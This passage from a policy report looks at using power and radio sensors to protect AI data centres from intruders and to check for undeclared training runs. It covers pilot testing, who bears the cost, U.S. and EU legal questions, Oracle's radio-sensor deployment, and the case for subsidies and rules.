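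The sensors should therefore have their own network, with no route to the servers or the building's controls, and should accept new software only from someone physically present. Such updates would be slow at this scale, which is another reason to keep the software simple.

The danger is greater if sensors can trigger automatic action. The backup system proposed by Choukse and colleagues could disconnect circuits in an emergency, so an intruder who falsified its readings might be able to shut down part of the site. A security sensor doesn't have to act that fast, so it can raise an alarm and let a person decide whether to cut the power.

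### What operators already measure

Operators have many sensors, but most are too slow to identify workloads. *Electricity Demand and Grid Impacts of AI Data Centers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI data centres have dense networks of temperature, humidity and airflow sensors connected to a central management system. These sensors help to control the cooling.

Besides its rack and panel meters, Meta has Dimmer, which records the power consumption of the main electrical equipment once a second. Meta's engineers considered a smoothing program that would start when the power dropped, but even this monitoring was too slow to trigger it in time.

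Other operators may measure much less. Industrial News' *Data centres lag on AI power visibility* reports that 23 per cent of 208 data-centre professionals surveyed in late 2025 didn't track power usage effectiveness at their main site. This is the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, and an operator can calculate it from two slow meters. Janitza, which commissioned the survey, sells power-monitoring equipment and so has an interest in such a result. The survey covered data centres in general, so the figure may be lower for large AI sites.

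### A pilot in four stages

An operator could test these remedies before buying sensors for a whole site. The plan below is an illustration, and no company or agency has announced one like it.

| Stage | Size | Test to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One rack for two weeks, with power smoothing on | Engineers start 59 undeclared jobs at random times, and the monitors detect all of them |
| 2 | Ten racks for two months, including a software update and a new power limit | After each change, the team has new reference recordings within a day and passes the first test again |
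| 3 | 1,000 GPUs for 30 days of normal work | No false alarms remain after grouping and comparison with the job schedule |
| 4 | One building for six months | A separate team secretly disconnects, moves or feeds old recordings to 20 sensors, and the security team notices each case within an hour |

The first stage uses 59 jobs because a monitor that detects only 95 per cent of such jobs would have less than a 5 per cent chance of detecting all 59. The jobs should vary in length and include some that resemble declared work.

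The third stage tests the target of ten false alarms a day. It covers 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, or 720,000 GPU-hours. If there are no false alarms in T GPU-hours, the true rate is probably below 3/T, which here is one per 240,000 GPU-hours, or ten a day across 100,000 GPUs. The calculation again assumes that alarms are independent, so the 30 days should include at least one event that affects many GPUs at once, such as a software update.

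Passing all four stages would show only that the operator can use the system to look for intruders. For outside verification, inspectors would have to repeat the tests without relying on the operator's job schedule. The undeclared jobs would also have to come from a team that keeps changing how it disguises them to evade the detector.

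## Costs, contracts and legal exposure

A monitor can work well and still cost the company that has to buy it more than it saves that company. Whoever runs the building or the servers pays for the sensors, the staff who check alarms and any downtime during installation. If the monitor stops a theft, most of the savings go to others, such as the developer whose model would have been stolen.

### Who pays and who gains

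The figures in this example are invented. A cloud company whose one large customer is an AI developer could monitor its site for $3 million a year. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of a break-in that the monitoring would stop. The break-in would cost the cloud company $50 million, the developer $200 million, and other firms and the public $300 million. Multiplying each loss by 2 per cent gives the expected saving per year.

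| Party | Yearly cost | Expected yearly saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $3 million | $1 million | −$2 million |
| Developer | 0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| Other firms and the public | 0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| Total | $3 million | $11 million | $8 million |

The monitoring saves almost four times what it costs, but the cloud company loses $2 million a year by buying it. Both would gain if the developer paid the cloud company $2.5 million a year. A deal is harder to reach if four developers share the site and each saves $1 million. None would cover the $2 million loss alone, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

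Nobody yet knows how well the sensors work at scale, which makes a private deal even less likely. Suppose they stop only a share q of the break-ins. Monitoring is worthwhile for everyone together if 11q > 3, which means q must exceed 27 per cent. It is worthwhile for the cloud company and the developer alone if 5q > 3, which means q must exceed 60 per cent. If q is between those two figures, the public would benefit from monitoring, but the companies have no reason to buy it.

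IFP's *Special Compute Zones* calls weak AI security "a clear market failure" for a similar reason. Even if the total cost is modest, companies may not pay for security that brings them too little in return. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) estimates that AI data centres need an extra $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion of extra computing.

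The operator gains even less from sensors used for outside verification. An honest operator might accept them because its rivals face the same checks or because it needs a licence, but one that intends to cheat is better off without them, whatever they cost.

### Sensors that operators already want

Some of the hardware may pay for itself, because operators buy power-quality analysers to find voltage dips, distorted current and failing equipment before these cause an outage. The most accurate class of analyser under the international standard IEC 61000-4-30 calculates its basic values about every 200 milliseconds. That is fast enough for the simulated detector of large training runs, and averaging over 200 milliseconds preserves about 94 per cent of the amplitude of a power swing that repeats every second.

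An analyser bought for reliability could therefore also be used to look for training runs if it stores the fast readings, but many keep only averages over several seconds or minutes. If reliability justified $2.5 million of the $3 million in the example, security would add $500,000 to the cloud company's costs and save it $1 million.

The argument is much weaker for probes on individual GPUs, because engineers protecting the power supply rarely need to know which kernel is running. Shared hardware is likely to be most useful for detecting grid disturbances and large training runs, and least useful for detecting an intruder on one server.

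### What tenants have agreed to

The main U.S. statute on security monitoring is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. It lets a company monitor its own information systems for security purposes, and another company's only with that company's written consent. A cloud company fitting probes to its own servers is therefore in a stronger legal position than a landlord fitting them to a tenant's, though the landlord can probably keep reading the meters on its own circuits.

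The U.S. Code also leaves contracts and trade secret protections intact. If a landlord has promised to keep a tenant's operating data confidential, the 2015 law doesn't release the landlord from that promise, even when the data might help an investigation. Existing contracts may have years to run, but new ones could settle the matter by specifying what each sensor records, how often, who may see the data and when the landlord must delete it.

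Bargaining power also affects which sensors can be installed. Bloomberg Government reports that data-centre owners, many of them technology giants, have largely set the security requirements for their own sites, so a contractor can hardly insist on sensors that the owner doesn't want. Owners have less power when they buy chips. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that so few companies make key AI hardware that buyers have little leverage, so even a large operator may struggle to get chip makers to build an electrical-current sensor into each GPU.

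### Uptime guarantees and mistaken alarms

Colocation landlords commonly promise power 99.999 per cent of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. Contracts often exclude planned maintenance from the total, but a technician who trips a breaker while fitting a probe would use up the allowance at once.

Cloud contracts usually compensate customers for downtime with credits against their bills. In its published service agreement for EC2, its machine-rental service, Amazon promises a credit of 10 per cent of a machine's monthly bill if the machine is available less than 99.5 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent if availability falls below 99 per cent. Large developers negotiate their own terms, but terms like Amazon's can make it expensive for a provider to shut machines down as a precaution after an alarm.

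The six-hour pause on 10,000 GPUs in the earlier example cost $180,000 in lost computing time. It would also reduce availability over a 30-day month to 99.2 per cent, so a 10 per cent credit on the monthly bill of $21.6 million would come to $2.16 million. An eight-hour pause would reduce availability to 98.9 per cent and triple the credit.

The cloud company might not owe a service credit for the shutdown. Amazon's terms let it suspend a customer whose use poses a security risk, and they exclude such suspensions from the uptime guarantee. This exclusion probably applies to the customer whose machines set off the alarm, but less clearly to a neighbouring customer whose machines the company shut down as a precaution. A contract for a monitored site should therefore specify what evidence is enough for a shutdown and who pays if the alarm is false.

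Missing an attack can cost the operator less than stopping work by mistake. Amazon's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months, however much the stolen data were worth. Such caps are one reason the developer bears so much of the loss in the invented example.

Installing a monitor can also create evidence against its owner. In 2014, a federal court in Minnesota let a group of banks pursue a negligence claim against the retailer Target after a data breach. The banks alleged, among other things, that Target had failed to heed warning signs as the attack began. The case was settled, so the court never decided how much attention Target had to give its warnings. An operator whose sensors raise thousands of false alarms has good reason to worry about dismissing a real one.

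The 2015 law creates no duty to warn others or to act on another company's warning. A company's duty to its own customers after its own alarm depends instead on the contract and on state law. No court appears to have considered that duty for an alarm based on power draw.

### Is a power reading a threat indicator?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over monitoring information systems and sharing "cyber threat indicators", but Congress wrote it with network data in mind. It defines monitoring as acquiring information that a system stores, processes or transmits. The current in a supply cable is not such information in the ordinary sense, although it can reveal something about the information being processed.

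Sharing fits the definitions more easily. An indicator may describe "anomalous activity that appears to indicate the existence of a security vulnerability", or any other attribute of a threat that the law allows a company to disclose. If idle servers draw unexplained bursts of power and the engineers suspect altered firmware, a description of the bursts would probably qualify, though a week of ordinary power readings probably wouldn't.

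The probe might count as a "defensive measure", which includes devices that detect a suspected threat. The law permits companies to operate defensive measures, but its protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and the sharing of indicators and measures. It does not cover operating a measure, so it does not protect an operator that cuts a customer's power by mistake.

An inspection regime would need its own legal basis, because outside verification fits the law's definitions poorly. A company that secretly trains a model on its own GPUs isn't threatening the security of an information system, so checking for secret training is hardly a "cybersecurity purpose". The law also excludes foreign powers from the organisations it covers.

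#### A law that keeps expiring

Even the existing protection is temporary, because the 2015 law expired at the end of September 2025 and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two gaps in coverage, and MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* lists 11 December 2026 as the end of the current extension.

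A long-term renewal has support in both parties. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Business associations, 35 in all, have asked Congress to keep that provision. Senate committee chairman Rand Paul will support a long-term renewal only if it also restricts government pressure on social media companies, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

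Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen much change in sharing, though he thought the law's uncertain status might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. That matters for power readings because nobody shares them yet, so every participant would be starting from nothing. Daniel also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI. Adding physical measurements to those definitions would be sensible.

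### Competition between those who share

Cloud companies and AI developers are rivals, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell one another. The 2015 law exempts the exchange of threat indicators for security purposes from antitrust law, but it doesn't permit companies to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

Sharing raw power readings could be risky because they may reveal spare capacity and training schedules. A short description of an anomaly carries much less risk.

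If the law lapsed again, companies could fall back on a 2014 joint statement in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement is guidance on how the agencies interpret the law, and it doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing.

The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Its NIS2 directive encourages companies to share threat information, but competition law still applies. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat current and future production capacity as sensitive information. A European scheme would be safer if a third party received the raw data and returned only warnings.

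### Privacy and wiretapping

The federal Wiretap Act prohibits intercepting the contents of electronic communications without consent or another legal exception. A meter that shows only how busy a rack is doesn't capture those contents. A fast probe might, if someone could reconstruct a user's prompt from its recordings, but no one has yet shown that this is practical from a power cable. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

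The 2015 law may reduce this risk because it authorises security monitoring "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A recording detailed enough to reveal a prompt would seem to meet the law's definition of monitoring, so the operator would be allowed to make it on its own systems. If the law lapsed, the operator would lose that defence for new recordings. It could still rely on other exceptions, such as consent, although some states require consent from everyone involved in a private communication.

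Before sharing an indicator, companies must also remove any personal information that they know is unrelated to a threat. This is easy for readings of a rack's power draw but harder for data from radio sensors, which may record that a particular employee's phone was in a particular room at 3 a.m. In the EU, such a record is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as is strictly necessary and proportionate.

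Constitutional limits apply when a government collects the readings. In 2018, a federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, which owns its electricity utility, was conducting a search when its meters recorded households' consumption every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable because its purpose was to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, but warned that shorter intervals or easier police access could change the result. The case is only a rough guide, since a data centre can't claim the privacy of a home, but it suggests that American courts would ask why a government inspector wanted the readings and how detailed they had to be.

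### When security data reach a regulator

Once a public body holds the data, competitors and journalists may ask to see it. The 2015 law exempts indicators shared under it from state and local disclosure laws and from the federal Freedom of Information Act. A bill text in the Cyber Policy Portal contains a similar exemption from the federal act. These exemptions don't automatically cover an inspector's routine readings or a city utility's billing records, whose protection would depend on ordinary exemptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

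Operators also fear that a security programme will become a way to regulate them. The U.S. Code bars governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities or to take enforcement action against those activities. It protects a company less if the company's readings suggest that it broke the law, although a separate list of permitted uses would still limit how agencies could use those readings.

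There is also an exception that lets agencies use indicators to develop new cybersecurity regulations. A company that voluntarily reports a hundred unexplained alarms might therefore contribute to a rule that later applies to it. This may be good policy, but the company's lawyers can reasonably advise it to send fewer reports.

### The government's side of the bargain

Companies that share data expect useful intelligence in return. The 2015 law requires agencies to have procedures for passing classified indicators to people with security clearances and for declassifying others, but agencies may lack the staff to carry them out. Daniel told Roll Call that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps companies defend vital services, had been sending fewer alerts. He blamed reduced staff and money.

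During a partial government shutdown in early 2026, CISA stopped a study of how a data-centre failure could spread to sectors such as healthcare. An industry official told Bloomberg Government that the agency had been largely silent since, though data-centre companies were still in regular contact with an FBI field office. The American Security Project says no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre.

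Governments also act more slowly than the equipment changes. NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's first draft a year after the White House asked for security standards. A federal agency typically starts preparing its budget about a year and a half before it can spend the money, while Nvidia has been introducing new AI chips roughly every year. An agency that buys sensors for today's racks may receive them when operators are already installing different racks.

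An agency with few specialists of its own has to rely on companies with something to sell, and radio monitoring offers an example.

### Oracle's radio sensors

On 11 February 2026, Bastille (2026), an American company that sells radio-monitoring equipment, announced an agreement with Oracle to deploy its sensors across Oracle's AI data centres worldwide. The sensors locate every transmitter in a building. Software then classifies each one by type and activity and checks whether it is allowed to be there. The system doesn't read the contents of transmissions.

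The system as described looks for devices that transmit on purpose, such as a hidden phone or an unauthorised wireless access point, and it might catch an intruder who smuggles data out by radio. It doesn't infer workloads from the faint emissions of GPUs, so it is not evidence that the current probes and training detectors would work in a large data centre.

The deployment shows that a large cloud company is willing to be publicly associated with extra sensors in its AI data centres. Radio sensors avoid several obstacles that current probes face, since they can be installed without opening a rack and reveal little about what customers are computing. Shared buildings are still a problem because radio waves pass from one tenant's area into the next. Bastille's *Securing Data Centers Against Wireless Threats* describes "segmented monitoring" for colocation that respects tenancy rules, but a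 neighbouring tenant's phone will still be within range of the sensors.

Nearly everything public about the deployment comes from the seller. An Oracle executive vice president confirmed the work in general terms, but the announcement omits the number of sites, price, detection rate and false-alarm rate. It describes a plan "to deploy" the system, while a Bastille page dated five days later states that Oracle "had deployed" it across its worldwide AI data centres. The companies had worked together for years, so some sites may already have had the system, but a buyer would want to know which statement was accurate.

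By March, Bastille was using Oracle as an example for government customers. Bastille's *How the U.S. Government Can Benefit From Commercial Data Center Security Practices* (2026) plausibly argues that wireless monitoring supports several controls in NIST's SP 800-53, including the one for system monitoring. It also cites Executive Order 14110 in support, although President Trump had revoked that order 14 months earlier. An agency considering such a system should ask for a trial in which its own staff hide transmitters and count how many the sensors find.

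### Changing the incentives

A **subsidy** would cover the operator's shortfall, but it wouldn't address confidentiality or lawsuits. In the invented example, $2.5 million a year would be enough to get the cloud company to buy monitoring that saves everyone else $10 million. However, public money could go to operators who would have bought the sensors anyway, or to sensors that don't work. It seems better to start by funding a few pilots and publishing the results, so that every operator can use the findings on false alarms.

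**Procurement conditions** apply to companies that want government business. An agency could require a cloud provider to install sensors and pass regular tests. Requiring the provider to share the readings is legally harder, because the 2015 law does not give agencies the power to make a contract conditional on sharing threat indicators. Other rules can require reports, as the defence contract rule already does. An agency could avoid much of the problem by asking for test results instead of raw readings.

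Congress could ease operators' fear of acting on a false alarm by giving them **liability protection** when they disconnect a machine in good faith. Full protection would leave customers to bear the cost of careless shutdowns, so the protection should be conditional. An operator might have to check a second source of evidence and restore service within a fixed time.

A neutral body could collect reports from rival companies and return warnings that don't name anyone. The IT-ISAC, through which technology companies share threat intelligence, already has data-centre members and could add a category for physical anomalies. Reporting through such a body would reduce the competition problem and some of the fear of regulators. It would also put sensitive information from many companies in one place, which is a good reason to collect only descriptions and leave the recordings with the companies.

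Insurers could charge less for monitored sites, and IAPS argues that a recognised security standard would help companies prove their security to insurers. Insurers would currently struggle to set the discount, because companies rarely report physical intrusions, according to the American Security Project, and there are no published figures on how many attacks power sensors prevent. Insurance also offers the least protection against the most serious attackers. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or ability to function.

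### Voluntary or compulsory

One argument for a voluntary scheme is that no detector has shown an acceptable false-alarm rate across a large site. A rule written now might force operators to install tens of thousands of probes whose alarms their security teams soon learn to ignore. Operators in a voluntary scheme can try different sensors and abandon those that fail. They may also report their mistakes more honestly if they don't risk a fine.

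Compulsory rules can also be slow. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026 for the final rule under the 2022 incident-reporting law, and the government then set a new target of September. RAND warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market. To comply, a company with 500 GPUs would need much of the same legal and engineering expertise as one with 100,000.

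A voluntary scheme, however, attracts only the companies that already take security seriously, and RAND reports that competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation. A company that pays for monitoring has higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. Such a rule can also protect people who have no contract with the operator. In the invented example, these people bear more than half of the expected loss.

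It seems better for operator-run monitoring to start as a voluntary, publicly funded programme, because the detectors need testing and the operators want them to work. If pilots succeed, a rule could require operators of the largest sites to achieve a result, such as finding most of the undeclared jobs that an assessor starts at random, and let them choose the sensors.

Outside verification can't rely on volunteers for long. Honest companies might join a trial to help develop the method, but an operator that planned a secret training run would decline. Verification therefore has to be a condition of something the operator needs, such as a licence, a supply of chips or a treaty that also binds its rivals.
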